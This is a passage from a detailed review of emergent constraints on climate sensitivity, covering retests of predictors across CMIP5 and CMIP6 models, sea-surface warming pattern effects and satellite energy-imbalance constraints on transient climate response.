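The refinement did suggest another possible cause. Modelling groups adjust their models until the simulated planet as a whole reflects the observed amount of sunlight. A model with too little cloud over warm water then needs too much over cold water to compensate, which links the errors in the two regions. Groups reuse code and tuning practices from older models, so a relationship that depends on this adjustment could persist from one generation of models to the next. It might still not hold on Earth,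 where clouds are not adjusted to match a target.

Hall and colleagues would count the CMIP5 result as evidence of some mechanism. Caldwell and colleagues would not rely on the constraint until somebody understands it. These positions are compatible, because a mechanism in the models may not exist in the real climate.

### Changing one model on purpose

Models from different groups differ in many ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one process. A perturbed-parameter ensemble avoids this by using many versions of one model with different values for its uncertain constants. Williamson and colleagues give the example of *climateprediction.net*, which ran such an ensemble with a British model. These ensembles can be far larger than CMIP, and researchers know what differs between the members. But every version has the same equations, including any that are wrong.

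Kamae, Shiogama and colleagues tested the mixing mechanism in *Lower-tropospheric mixing as a constraint on cloud feedback* by combining several perturbed-parameter ensembles. The ensembles were built from two versions of one atmospheric model that use different schemes for clouds, convection and turbulence. Climate sensitivity ranged from 2.1 to 10.4 K across the ensembles, a much wider range than in CMIP.

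The mixing index rose and fell with ECS as expected in only about half of the ensembles, because in the rest, thick mid-level clouds over the equatorial ocean also differed greatly and had a large effect on ECS. The index could still constrain the feedback from low clouds. The experiment therefore supports the proposed link between mixing and low clouds, but not the inference from low clouds to ECS. In CMIP, that inference holds only to the extent that mid-level clouds happen to differ less, or to differ in the same direction.

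Success in a perturbed-parameter ensemble is not enough either, because relationships found by varying one model's constants often fail to carry over to models with different equations. Knutti's team used such an ensemble to study the seasonal temperature cycle as a predictor of ECS, but the correlation between the two changed sign between CMIP3 and CMIP5.

### Why single feedbacks make better targets

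The mixing index illustrates an argument for constraining feedbacks one at a time. ECS depends on several feedbacks and the forcing, so a predictor of one feedback can lose its correlation with ECS when another feedback changes. Schlund and colleagues found that nearly all the ECS constraints they tested weakened in CMIP6, and they recommend treating each one as a constraint on the process it actually targets.

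A narrower target also makes contradictions easier to interpret. Two predictors may imply different values of ECS because one reflects low clouds and the other high clouds. Hall and colleagues would regard neither as confirmed and would reformulate each as a constraint on the cloud feedback it reflects, which removes the conflict.

The disadvantage is that a well-understood feedback may have little influence on ECS. Caldwell and colleagues considered including the brightening of clouds outside the tropics, one of the better-verified mechanisms, but left it out because its predictor correlated poorly with ECS. Even an important feedback contributes only part of the total uncertainty. If the uncertainty is 0.3 watts per square metre per degree for low clouds and 0.25 for everything else, and the two are independent, the total is √(0.3² + 0.25²), or 0.39. Halving the low-cloud uncertainty reduces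 the total only to 0.29, and even eliminating it would leave 0.25.

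## Retesting the constraint on new climate models

Every few years, modelling groups release a new generation of climate models, and researchers can check whether a published correlation reappears in it. The new simulations did not exist when researchers chose the constraint's predictor, region and months, so they could not have adjusted those choices to fit the new results. If the new models are independent of the old ones, an accidental correlation has a 1 in 40 chance of passing a 5% significance test with the right sign.

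Caldwell and colleagues point out, however, that CMIP5 models are modified versions of earlier ones and so are not fully independent of them. An accidental relationship can therefore reappear if it depends on code or tuning that the groups kept. Williamson and colleagues note that many cloud schemes were new in CMIP6, which makes this less of a problem for clouds in that generation.

A genuine constraint can also fail a retest. With 20 independent models, a true correlation of 0.5 would miss the 5% significance level more than a third of the time. The relationship might depend on a process that only one generation of models includes. Or modellers might use the constraint to correct their models, which would leave too little variation in X to detect a correlation. Caldwell and colleagues could not see how either of the last two explanations would apply to the constraints they tested between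 CMIP3 and CMIP5, so they counted a failed retest against a constraint's credibility.

### Four failures out of five

Caldwell and colleagues recalculated five older predictors for CMIP5, and all but Volodin's failed. The four that failed were the seasonal temperature cycle and three predictors that John Fasullo and Kevin Trenberth had proposed.

Two constraints that Fasullo and Trenberth published in 2012 used relative humidity from May to August. They mapped the correlation between humidity and ECS across latitudes and heights in the CMIP3 models, and picked the two regions where it was strongest: a dry zone in the middle of the troposphere south of the equator, and a moist zone lower down near the equator. In 16 CMIP3 models, the correlation was −0.81 for the dry zone and 0.65 for the moist zone, but in 23 CMIP5 models these fell to −0.26 and 0.15. On the equivalent map for CMIP5, the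 moist zone's correlation had disappeared, while the dry zone's had weakened and moved towards the surface.

Picking the regions with the strongest correlations on a map makes this kind of failure likely, because some of that strength is due to chance and does not carry over to new models. Caldwell and colleagues concluded that the correlations in the two regions were almost certainly spurious, although humidity across the whole tropics might still be a useful predictor.

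The third predictor, from 2010, was the southern hemisphere's energy balance. Grise, Polvani and Fasullo (2015), in *Reexamining the relationship between climate sensitivity and the Southern Hemisphere radiation budget*, found that it was correlated with ECS only in models whose subtropical clouds reflect too much sunlight today. Most CMIP3 models had this error. Only about half of the CMIP5 models did, and this improvement made the correlation nearly vanish in the newer ensemble. The original explanation involved the Southern Ocean, but they found no physical reason for clouds there to be connected to ECS. The apparent connection seems to come from tuning, which links errors over the Southern Ocean to errors in the subtropics.

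### Eleven constraints in CMIP6

Schlund and colleagues retested 11 constraints on ECS, all published before the CMIP6 results were available. They used every model with suitable public data, up to 28 from CMIP5 and 42 from CMIP6. Ten of the predictors involve clouds directly or indirectly, and the other is Ψ, Cox and colleagues' measure of temperature variability.

Three of the cloud-related predictors measure errors in a model's present climate. One, from Su's team, compares each model's tropical humidity at different heights with satellite data. The other two, proposed by Tian, are the error in rainfall over the south-eastern Pacific and the difference between humidity errors in the southern and northern tropical Pacific.

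The table gives the squared correlation with ECS, R², and the 66% range for ECS.

| Predictor | R² in CMIP5 | R² in CMIP6 | ECS using CMIP5 (K) | ECS using CMIP6 (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined mixing index, S + D (Sherwood) | 0.41 | 0.16 | 3.42 ± 0.65 | 3.67 ± 1.06 |
| Low-cloud reflectivity response (Brient and Schneider) | 0.38 | 0.12 | 3.72 ± 0.59 | 4.32 ± 1.07 |
| Tropical and midlatitude cloud contrast (Volodin) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 3.74 ± 0.64 | 4.21 ± 1.04 |
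| South-eastern Pacific rainfall (Tian) | 0.33 | <0.01 | 3.87 ± 0.67 | 3.84 ± 1.09 |
| Temperature variability, Ψ (Cox) | 0.31 | 0.01 | 3.03 ± 0.73 | 3.71 ± 1.09 |
| Large-scale mixing, D (Sherwood) | 0.28 | 0.03 | 3.65 ± 0.64 | 3.77 ± 1.06 |
| Pacific humidity contrast (Tian) | 0.24 | 0.06 | 3.88 ± 0.75 | 4.15 ± 1.10 |
| Edge of the Hadley cell (Lipat) | 0.18 | <0.01 | 2.97 ± 0.75 | 3.75 ± 1.11 |
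| Small-scale mixing, S (Sherwood) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 3.07 ± 0.73 | 3.48 ± 1.07 |
| Tropical humidity profile (Su) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 3.30 ± 0.88 | 3.77 ± 1.35 |
| Seasonal low-cloud response (Zhai) | 0.05 | 0.62 | 3.35 ± 0.74 | 3.79 ± 0.67 |

R² fell from CMIP5 to CMIP6 for every predictor except Zhai's. Eight of the 11 relationships were significant at the 5% level in CMIP5, and five were in CMIP6. Those five used S, the combined mixing index, and the predictors of Brient and Schneider, Volodin, and Zhai. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce five significant relationships, so at least some of them are probably real features of the models.

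Statistical significance is a weak test, though. The small-scale mixing index S was significant only in CMIP6, even though its R² was slightly lower there, because more models were tested. S is also part of the combined index, so their results are not independent. With a perfect measurement, an R² of 0.12 narrows the spread in ECS by 6%, and Volodin's 0.18 narrows it by 9%. Only Zhai's predictor could narrow it substantially, by 38%.

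The result for D raises doubts about the earlier tests of mechanism. Caldwell and colleagues had judged D one of four credible constraints, yet it explained almost nothing in CMIP6. S and the combined index, which they had rejected, did better.

### Wider ranges and higher estimates

The constrained ranges were on average 51% wider with CMIP6 than with CMIP5, mostly because the models' own spread was larger. The standard deviation of ECS rose 47%, from 0.74 K in the CMIP5 models to 1.08 K in the CMIP6 models, so the ranges would have widened by about that much even if every correlation had held. With perfect measurements, the 11 relationships would have reduced the spread by an average of only 14% in CMIP5 and 7% in CMIP6, or 15% and 4% without Zhai's.

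The best estimates of ECS rose by an average of 12%, although the observations had not changed. Only 2 of 28 CMIP5 models had an ECS above 4.5 K, compared with 14 of 42 CMIP6 models. The predictors did not shift enough to account for the difference. The average Ψ, for example, was 0.16 K in both generations, but the average ECS of the models used to calculate it rose from 3.3 to 3.8 K. The fitted line therefore moved upwards, so the same measured Ψ gave a higher ECS.

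The relationship between Ψ and ECS broke down completely in CMIP6. Cox and colleagues' published line gives an ECS of about 1.2 + 12.1Ψ. For the French model CNRM-ESM2-1, which has a Ψ of 0.08 K, the line gives about 2.2 K, but the model's ECS is 4.8 K. For the Norwegian model NorESM2-MM, which has a Ψ of 0.31 K, it gives about 5 K, but the model's ECS is 2.5 K. NorESM2-MM is an outlier, but excluding it only raises the CMIP6 R² from 0.01 to about 0.07. Because the CMIP6 line is almost flat, the constrained estimate of 3.71 ± 1.09 K is little more than the models' average and spread.

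The regression line can also shift between model generations even when the correlation stays strong within each one. Caldwell and colleagues describe two measures of how accurately models simulate present-day clouds, both proposed by Stephen Klein's team. Each correlated strongly with cloud feedback in two successive generations of models, but much less strongly when the generations were pooled. Checking only the correlation among the new models would miss this shift. A stricter test would check how well the line fitted to the old models predicts the new models' results.

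### The constraint that improved

Zhai's team measured how much low cloud cover over subtropical oceans changes as the sea warms and cools with the seasons. In models with a higher ECS, cloud cover tends to fall more as the water warms. The original paper combined CMIP3 and CMIP5 models and estimated an ECS of 3.90 K, with a standard deviation of 0.45 K. But Schlund and colleagues found that the relationship was not significant when they used all 26 CMIP5 models with available data.

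The difference came from the choice of models. With the original CMIP5 models, apart from one whose data were not publicly available, R² was 0.38. Adding 11 others reduced it to 0.05. Three of the 11 caused most of this drop: two versions of a model from Princeton (GFDL-ESM2G and GFDL-ESM2M) and one French model (IPSL-CM5B-LR). Their low clouds shrink strongly in warm seasons, by 1.9 to 2.6 percentage points per degree, but their ECS is only 2.4 to 2.6 K. Without these three, R² for the full set rises to about 0.35. Excluding them only because they don't fit would be circular, since a constraint should hold even when such models are included.

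The CMIP6 result also relies on six very sensitive models with a strong cloud response. Without them, R² falls from 0.62 to about 0.10. Removing the most sensitive models would weaken even a genuine relationship, but some of these six are also closely related. Three are versions of the American model CESM2, and two are British models with the same physical core. Keeping only one model from each group still gives an R² of about 0.52, so the duplicates explain little of the result.

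Zhai's constraint therefore has a plausible mechanism and a strong result in models that its authors had never seen. It also has a poor record in the full CMIP5 ensemble. CMIP7 offers a further test. The line through the CMIP6 models is roughly

ECS = 2.8 − 0.77X

where X is the change in low cloud cover in percentage points per degree. A new model in which cloud cover falls by 2 points per degree should have an ECS of about 4.3 K, give or take 0.65 K. The same line would have given GFDL-ESM2M an ECS of 4.8 K, twice its actual value.

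### Why the relationships weakened

Chance probably explains some of the failures. Tian's rainfall predictor and Lipat's Hadley cell predictor explained less than 1% of the variance in CMIP6, as one would expect if the original correlations were accidental. But chance cannot easily explain the results as a whole. If none of the relationships were real, about half of them should have changed sign, and only Su's did. Some of the predictors overlap, so this is weaker evidence than 11 independent tests.

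Small ensembles are another likely cause. Schlund and colleagues suspect that researchers have often fitted relationships to too few models to get a stable result, and that other constraints are as sensitive as Zhai's to the choice of models.

Their main explanation is new cloud physics. In CMIP3 and CMIP5, models differed in cloud feedback mainly because of low clouds in the subtropics, where most of the predictors are measured or have their proposed effect. Mark Zelinka's team found that the high sensitivity of some CMIP6 models came partly from clouds over the Southern Ocean. In many newer models, these clouds contain more supercooled water, which is liquid below 0°C. With less ice to turn into liquid as the climate warms, the clouds thicken and brighten less, so they offset less of the warming. A predictor based on subtropical clouds contains little information about this change.

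A simple calculation shows how a good predictor of one process can become a poor predictor of ECS. Suppose that subtropical clouds contribute a standard deviation of 0.6 K to the models' ECS, and everything else contributes an independent 0.4 K. A predictor that measures the subtropical part perfectly has an R² of

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.69

If the contribution from everything else grows to 0.9 K, R² falls to 0.31, even though the predictor measures subtropical clouds just as well as before. With these invented numbers, the total spread grows from 0.72 to 1.08 K, close to the actual increase between CMIP5 and CMIP6.

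If this explanation is right, the CMIP5 constraints gave ranges that were too narrow even where their mechanisms were real, because the older models treated Southern Ocean clouds too similarly for the uncertainty about those clouds to show up in the fit.

This can be tested by correlating the same predictors with cloud feedback instead of ECS. Peter Caldwell, a referee for Schlund (2020), noted in the correspondence published alongside the paper that the team could have done this. Another referee, Thorsten Mauritsen, had argued that the shift towards higher ECS meant that most of the constraints were really constraints on cloud feedback. The paper mentions this point, but the team did not rerun the analysis.

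New cloud physics explains the failure of Ψ less well. Temperature variability should reflect all the feedbacks together, so a predictor based on it ought to remain more reliable when a new feedback becomes important. Cox's group later attributed the failure to its assumption of a constant forcing ratio.

Constraints based on the warming trend have been more stable. Katarzyna Tokarska's team used recent warming to constrain the transient climate response and obtained similar results from CMIP5 and CMIP6. Williamson and colleagues list best estimates of 1.67 K from one CMIP5 study and 1.60 and 1.68 K from two CMIP6 studies. These estimates depend on assumptions about past forcing and natural variability, and a new generation of models may not correct errors in those assumptions.

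### Retests beyond climate sensitivity

Constraints on rainfall have had similar difficulties. They are used to estimate hydrologic sensitivity, the percentage increase in global precipitation per degree of warming. Water vapour releases heat when it condenses into rain, and this heat roughly balances the energy that the atmosphere loses by radiation. Water vapour also heats the atmosphere by absorbing sunlight. If this absorption increases more strongly as the air becomes moister, less extra heat from condensation is needed to maintain the balance, so precipitation increases less.

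In 2015, DeAngelis's team used this reasoning to propose a constraint based on how clear-sky absorption of sunlight varies with water vapour. This constraint lowered the CMIP5 average for hydrologic sensitivity by 40% and the spread by 35%. Watanabe's team later added a predictor based on the infrared radiation that low clouds send to the surface, and estimated hydrologic sensitivity at 1.8% per degree, compared with a model average of 2.6%.

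Pendergrass (2020), in *The Global‐Mean Precipitation Response to CO2‐Induced Warming in CMIP6 Models*, found that the first relationship had weakened in CMIP6 and argued that the second does not apply to hydrologic sensitivity. Watanabe's estimate is lower than all of the CMIP6 models, which range from 2.1 to 3.1% per degree. The models could all be too high, but the estimate would need strong independent support, which the retest did not provide.

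Like the snow constraint, constraints on sea ice and tropical land carbon have survived retesting. Thackeray and colleagues found that the sea ice constraint, which is similar to the one for snow, also held in CMIP6, although it was slightly weaker. The constraint on tropical land carbon from year-to-year changes in carbon dioxide held in both an early set of carbon-cycle models and CMIP5. In all three cases, X and Y describe the same part of the climate on different timescales, so a new disagreement between models about another part of the climate is less likely to break the relationship.

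## Checking that the observation means the same on Earth as in the models

Retests on new models cannot reveal an error that every generation of models shares. Constraints based on recent warming gave similar results in CMIP5 and CMIP6, but they hold only if the Earth's warming had the same causes as the models' warming. If something missing from the simulations slowed the real warming, the constraint will underestimate sensitivity, however strong the correlation across models.

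Researchers disagree about whether this has happened. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, used temperatures up to 2024 and estimated a TCR of 1.81 K, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33 K. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, added satellite measurements for 2001–2024 and proposed a range of 1.9 to 2.6 K.

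### Why past warming should track TCR

As the surface warms, it loses more heat both to space and to the deep ocean. Let λ be the extra loss to space for each degree of warming, as before, and let κ (kappa) be the extra heat that the deep ocean takes up. Over a few decades, these losses roughly balance the rise in forcing ΔQ, so the warming is

ΔT = ΔQ / (λ + κ)

TCR is the warming when the forcing is that of doubled carbon dioxide, Q₂ₓ. Dividing one expression by the other removes λ and κ:

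TCR = (Q₂ₓ / ΔQ) ΔT

If every model has the same forcing, those that have warmed more should have a higher TCR. Applying this to the Earth also requires assuming that its forcing has risen as it did in the models, that internal variability contributed little to its warming, and that λ and κ will keep their present values.

Aerosols put the first assumption in doubt. To use invented figures, if the Earth has warmed by 0.8 K while the forcing rose by 1.8 watts per square metre, and Q₂ₓ is 4, then TCR is 1.8 K. If aerosol pollution actually held the rise in forcing to 1.5, the same warming implies a TCR of 2.1 K. Boardman and colleagues cite estimates of today's aerosol forcing from −1.6 to −0.6 watts per square metre. A model with high sensitivity and strong aerosol cooling can therefore reproduce 20th-century warming as well as a model with low sensitivity and weak cooling.

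Researchers reduce this problem by starting in the 1970s or later, because greenhouse gases have risen quickly since then while global aerosol forcing has changed relatively little.

Internal variability is harder to avoid, because the Pacific can warm or cool the globe for decades at a time. In *Accounting for Pacific climate variability increases projected global warming*, Liang, Gillett and Monahan (2024) warn that the observed trend therefore combines this variability with the response to forcing, and that projections based on it may be biased.

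### Estimates from the warming record

Jiménez-de-la-Cuesta and Mauritsen (2019), Tokarska et al. (2020) and Nijsse et al. (2020) used this approach earlier. Tokarska et al. estimated a TCR of 1.6 ± 0.4 K (66% range), and Nijsse et al. estimated 1.7 ± 0.7 K (90% range). All three teams found that the most sensitive models had warmed too fast to match the observed record.

Boardman and colleagues wanted to know whether the record warmth of 2023 and 2024 changed this. They took one run from each of 31 CMIP6 models and calculated the warming from the 1975–1985 average to the 2014–2024 average. They calculated the observed warming in the same way, using the mean of four temperature datasets.

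Boardman and colleagues list each model's warming and TCR, and a least-squares line through those values is roughly

TCR = 0.61 + 1.46 ΔT

On this line, a TCR of 1.81 K corresponds to an observed warming of about 0.82 K. The British model UKESM1-0-LL warmed by 1.44 K and has a TCR of 2.79 K, so it looks much too sensitive. But two models that warmed by very close to the observed amount have very different TCRs. The French model CNRM-CM6-1-HR warmed by 0.84 K and has a TCR of 2.48 K, while the Norwegian model NorESM2-MM warmed by 0.83 K and has a TCR of 1.33 K. Across all 31 models, past warming explains only about 54% of the variance in TCR.

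This scatter is the main source of the uncertainty in the estimate. When Boardman and colleagues multiplied their allowance for internal variability in the observed warming by 2.7, the largest factor implied by any model, the 90% range widened only from 1.28–2.33 K to 1.18–2.42 K. The theory has no added constant, but the team included one in the fitted line to absorb systematic biases and regression dilution. That constant, 0.61, makes up a third of the estimate.

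In the published review of Boardman and colleagues' paper, an anonymous referee objected that averaging over 11 years gives little weight to 2023 and 2024, the two years the study was about. If each were 0.2 K warmer than the trend, for example, together they would raise the 11-year average by only 0.04 K and the estimated TCR by 0.05 K. The team found that using a five-year average instead made no significant difference. A low weight is also reasonable because a strong El Niño helped warm both years.

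The new best estimate is about 0.1 K higher than the three earlier ones, mainly because the British HadCRUT5 temperature dataset shows more warming this century than the version it replaced. Adding the years from 2020 to 2024 raised the estimate by less than 0.05 K. The result agrees closely with the IPCC's range for TCR, but the referee pointed out that the IPCC had used the three earlier studies to set that range, so the agreement is not independent support.

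### The pattern of sea-surface warming

The assumption about λ may be the weakest, because λ depends on where the ocean warms. *Energy budget diagnosis of changing climate feedback* explains that warming in the western tropical Pacific damps global warming far more than warming elsewhere does. Air rises over the western Pacific and carries the heat upward, which makes the lower atmosphere more stable over distant parts of the tropics where air sinks. Low clouds spread under the stable air and reflect more sunlight. Climate scientists call this dependence on location the pattern effect.

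Recent warming has been concentrated in the western Pacific. *The Antarctic ozone hole and the pattern effect on climate sensitivity* reports that the eastern tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean cooled from 1979 to 2021 while most of the planet warmed. Most models instead simulate more warming in the eastern tropical Pacific than in the west.

Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues (2024), in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming*, examined how this mismatch affects the constraint. They first reproduced the usual result. Across 59 models from CMIP5 and CMIP6, the warming rate from 1981 to 2014 had a correlation of 0.68 with ECS. The observed rate of 0.18°C per decade implied an ECS of 2.7°C (1.5 to 3.9) and a TCR of 1.6°C (1.1 to 2.1).

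They then calculated λ for the recent past in eight models that had enough output, and converted it into an effective climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide if λ kept its recent value. Effective sensitivity accounted for 61% of the variance in warming rates among the individual runs, and runs with a value near 2°C warmed at about the observed rate. In the models, the ocean warms in a similar pattern over recent decades and over the long term, so effective sensitivity is close to ECS and past warming is a good predictor of ECS across the ensemble.

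The models' link between high equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) and fast recent warming does not seem to hold on Earth. When researchers ran the atmospheric parts of these models with the observed sea temperatures, even models with a high ECS had a low effective sensitivity, consistent with the observed warming rate. A high-ECS model may therefore warm too fast because its ocean warms in the wrong places, in which case it is wrong to use the fast warming as evidence against its ECS, as this constraint does.

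To see how large the error could be, suppose that λ will be 1.0 in the long run, κ is 0.8 and Q₂ₓ is 4. The planet's TCR is then 4 / 1.8, or 2.2 K, and its ECS is 4 K. If the recent pattern has temporarily raised λ to 1.5, the planet has warmed like one with a TCR of 4 / 2.3, or 1.7 K, and an ECS of 2.7 K. If no model reproduces the pattern, the models' points still lie close to the fitted line, and nothing in the fit indicates that the estimate is too low.

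Armour and colleagues conclude that recent warming provides very little information about climate sensitivity, and that evidence against high values must come from elsewhere. They support this with runs of one full climate model in which they made the ocean warm in a more realistic pattern by either steering the winds or adding Antarctic meltwater.

Boardman and colleagues acknowledge the pattern effect but do not correct for it. They say that its estimated size depends on the sea temperature dataset, and that most studies of it concern ECS rather than TCR. The second point is weak because Armour and colleagues repeated their analysis for TCR and found similar results. The warming-based range is therefore probably too low, at least at its upper end.

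How much too low the estimate is depends on what caused the pattern, which researchers still dispute. If internal variability caused the pattern, it should fade, and warming should speed up. If the pattern is a response to greenhouse gases that the models get wrong, it could last for decades. Warming would then stay slow while the pattern lasted, and the low estimate would remain a fair guide to near-term warming even if ECS is high.

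### Sunlight and infrared in the energy imbalance

Satellites provide a second test of the models. NASA's CERES instruments have tracked Earth's energy imbalance continuously since 2001. The imbalance has more than doubled since 1976–1995, according to an annual update of climate indicators led by Forster (2026).

Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, compared the satellite record for 2001–2023 with 37 CMIP6 models. The trend in the total imbalance had no clear relationship to ECS, but the trends in its two components, absorbed sunlight and emitted infrared radiation, did. The Earth is absorbing more sunlight and losing more infrared radiation, and models with low sensitivity simulate only small changes in both.

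Two invented models show why the total is uninformative. In the first, absorbed sunlight rises by 0.7 watts per square metre per decade and infrared loss rises by 0.3. In the second, absorbed sunlight rises by 0.3 and infrared loss falls by 0.1. The imbalance grows by 0.4 in both, but for different reasons. The first model is warming fast, so it radiates more, and its shrinking ice and clouds reflect less sunlight. The second is warming so slowly that the added carbon dioxide still reduces its infrared loss.

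All the models with an ECS below 2.5 K had very weak trends in both components. Trends in models with an ECS of up to 2.93 K fell outside the satellite range, even at the 99.999% level of their simulated distributions. No model has enough runs to show such rare outcomes directly, so the 99.999% figure depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Above 4 K, the models' trends varied widely and showed little relationship to ECS. The comparison is therefore evidence against low sensitivity but sets no clear upper limit.

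Myhre and colleagues checked whether aerosols or the warming pattern could explain the result. The decline in aerosol cooling adds about 0.16 watts per square metre per decade in both the models and observational estimates. Models with an ECS of 2.5 K could match the observed trend in sunlight only if that figure were at least 50% too low. Giving the models the observed sea temperatures brought their trends closer to the satellite record, but a low-sensitivity Norwegian model still fell well short.

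In the same study, however, the observed increase in absorbed sunlight per degree of warming was larger than in any of the models, even the most sensitive ones. All the models may therefore be missing something that affects how much sunlight Earth absorbs. If so, the sensitive models' closer match to observations does not show that their sensitivity is right.

### Why the two estimates of TCR differ

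Gyuleva and colleagues used the satellite comparison to constrain TCR and compared the result with a constraint based on temperature. They plotted each model's sunlight trend against its infrared trend, and the points lay near a straight line. As their predictor, they used a model's position along that line, which had a correlation of 0.73 with its TCR.

They also tried to remove internal variability from the observations. Using models with many runs, they fitted a regression that takes a map of surface temperatures from a single run and estimates how far that run departs from its model's average. They then applied it to the observed map for each year. The correction raised the observed warming trend for 1981–2014 by 0.026 K per decade and the resulting TCR by 0.21 K. The correction for 1981–2024 was smaller, at 0.010 K per decade. The team concluded that TCR estimates based on trends ending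 in 2014 were about 0.3 K too low, partly because of variability and partly because they lacked the later years.

| Study | Predictor | Period | Best estimate of TCR | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boardman and colleagues | Warming | 1975–2024 | 1.81 K | 1.28 to 2.33 K |
| Gyuleva and colleagues | Warming, uncorrected | 1981–2024 | 1.7 K | 1.2 to 2.2 K |
| Gyuleva and colleagues | Warming, corrected | 1981–2024 | 1.8 K | upper end 2.3 K |
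| Gyuleva and colleagues | Warming, corrected | 2001–2024 | 2.0 K | upper end 2.6 K |
| Gyuleva and colleagues | Sunlight and infrared trends, uncorrected | 2001–2024 | 2.4 K | 1.8 to 3.0 K |

Both teams obtain a best estimate of about 1.8 K from the long temperature record. The higher range comes from the satellite data and from starting the temperature trend in 2001.

Neither source is decisive. The team acknowledges that the rise from 1.8 to 2.0 K with the later start is small enough for internal variability to explain. At the European Geosciences Union's 2026 meeting, Gyuleva and colleagues added that constraints from shorter, more recent trends are much more uncertain. The satellite estimate relies on a single series of instruments. Ocean temperature measurements from automated floats support the growth in the total imbalance, but they can't show how it divides into sunlight and infrared,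 and the constraint depends on that division.

The proposed range of 1.9 to 2.6 K is where the satellite estimate overlaps the corrected temperature estimates. Its lower end comes from the corrected satellite estimate, and its upper end comes from the temperature estimate for 2001–2024. Gyuleva and colleagues note that a more cautious choice, the 1981–2024 trend, would have given an upper end of 2.3 K. An overlap is a poor measure of confidence because it gets narrower as the two estimates move apart. The uncorrected ranges of 1.2–2.2 K and 1.8–3.0 K overlap only between 1.8 and 2.2 K, which would look like a precise result even though each best estimate lies outside the other's range.

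The correction for variability also depends on the models, because the regression was trained on simulated variability. It may not fully account for a pattern that the models rarely or never produce. Gyuleva and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy for the pattern effect.

More years of data would help the temperature constraint, where variability and differences between models contribute about equally to the uncertainty. They would do little for the satellite constraint, because its uncertainty comes mainly from the scatter of the models around the fitted line. Only better models or a better predictor can reduce that scatter.

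### The size of the imbalance

Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity*, used the average size of the imbalance instead of its trend. By the energy budget equation, the imbalance N is

N = Q − λΔT

A sensitive model has a small λ, so it loses less energy and should have a larger imbalance today.

Before comparing the models with the Earth, the team had to make sure that the two quantities were equivalent. With no added forcing, a model's imbalance should settle near zero. Most models settle somewhat away from zero because they do not conserve energy exactly, and in the most extreme cases the error is several watts per square metre. The team subtracted this false imbalance from each model. The raw satellite measurements are also off by several watts per square metre, so CERES scientists shift them to match the heat gained by the ocean from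 2005 to 2015.

After these corrections, 13 of 30 models agreed with the observed average for 2001–2025. The imbalance was closely related to ECS, much as a simple two-layer ocean model predicted, and the observations favoured an ECS of 3 to 5 K. In the two-layer model, an ECS of 3 K corresponds to a TCR of about 1.8 K, and an ECS of 5 K to roughly 2.3 K. This result is compatible with the upper half of Boardman and colleagues' range and most of Gyuleva and colleagues' range.

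Bimpiri and colleagues interpret the trend differently from Myhre and colleagues. Most models underestimate the trend, but their imbalance starts above the observed value and ends below it, so its average is about right. Bimpiri and colleagues think this makes internal variability or incorrect forcing a more likely explanation for the underestimate than sensitivities that are too low. In the early 2000s, the cool eastern Pacific had extra low cloud, which kept the imbalance small. The region later warmed, and the loss of cloud may have added to the trend. If so, the warming pattern has biased the two constraints in opposite directions, by slowing the warming since 1980 and steepening the trend in absorbed sunlight since 2001.

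Gyuleva and colleagues' correction barely changed their satellite estimate, so it does not support this explanation. But if the models cannot produce the observed pattern, a regression trained on them may not capture that pattern's effect.

The team also found that some simulated trends were artefacts. CMIP6 modellers join a historical run that ends in 2014 to a future-scenario run, and some models' results jump where the two meet. The American model CESM2 shifts downward, probably because the scenario assumes an average amount of volcanic aerosol although no major eruption followed. Without the shift, its trend for 1995–2035 would double to about 0.34 watts per square metre per decade. The Korean model KACE-1-0-G shifts upward, which is probably the only reason its trend matches the satellite observations.

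Bimpiri and colleagues could test another constraint against observed warming. They used the energy imbalance in 2001–2012 to predict the warming between that period and 2013–2024, and the line fitted through all the model runs predicted it correctly. However, the slope was almost the same among runs of a single model, which all have the same sensitivity. Runs that happened to be cool in the first period had a larger imbalance and then warmed more. The prediction succeeded because of internal variability, so its success is weak evidence about the models' feedbacks.

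### No model matches both records

Gyuleva and colleagues found that no CMIP6 model reproduced both the warming since 1981 and the trends in sunlight and infrared since 2001, even after they corrected for variability. When they measured the warming from 2001 as well, one family of models reproduced both.

Douville and Allan (2026), in *Constraints on Climate Change Stabilization Based on Observations of Earth's Energy Imbalance*, describe a similar paradox for 1985–2023. Models in which Earth's energy imbalance grows faster also tend to warm faster (correlation 0.5). Yet most models underestimate the growth of the imbalance and overestimate the warming, so using this relationship to correct one error makes the other worse.

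Compensating errors could produce this. Douville and Allan point out that different combinations of forcing and feedback can lead to similar temperatures. Modellers also adjust their models, directly or indirectly, to match the temperature record and the total imbalance. Gyuleva and colleagues argue that a quantity loses its power to constrain models once modellers tune to it, because a model can then match it for the wrong reasons. As far as they know, nobody systematically tunes sunlight and infrared separately, which may be why the models differ much more in those.

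Douville and Allan used the temperature and imbalance records to constrain the future imbalance. Their statistical method updates the mean and spread of the models with the observations. Under high emissions, using temperature alone lowered the projected imbalance for 2050 and narrowed its range by 18%. Using the imbalance record alone raised the projection but barely narrowed the range. Using both raised the projection and narrowed the range by 35%. Under low emissions, the earliest likely date for the imbalance to start shrinking moved from 2032 to 2043.

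A narrower range is surprising when the two records shift the estimate in opposite directions. The method assumes that the Earth lies within the models' distribution, and Douville and Allan acknowledge that the fast growth of the observed imbalance challenges this assumption. They tested the method by treating runs of CMIP5 models as observations, and found that it almost always reduced the error. That test cannot detect a mistake common to CMIP5 and CMIP6, because the simulated observations contain it too.

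If cleaner air over East Asia explains much of the recent growth in the imbalance, the models may not continue to underestimate that growth. A constraint that assumes they will would then overestimate the future imbalance.

### Errors that every model shares

Sanderson and colleagues argue that simplifications shared across models can create an emergent relationship. Their main evidence comes from perturbed-parameter ensembles, where X and Y both depend on the few parameters that researchers vary, so strong correlations between them are almost guaranteed. In 2005, Piani's team used a very large ensemble of this kind to constrain ECS. The relationships they found were statistically robust within the ensemble but did not predict the sensitivity of CMIP models.

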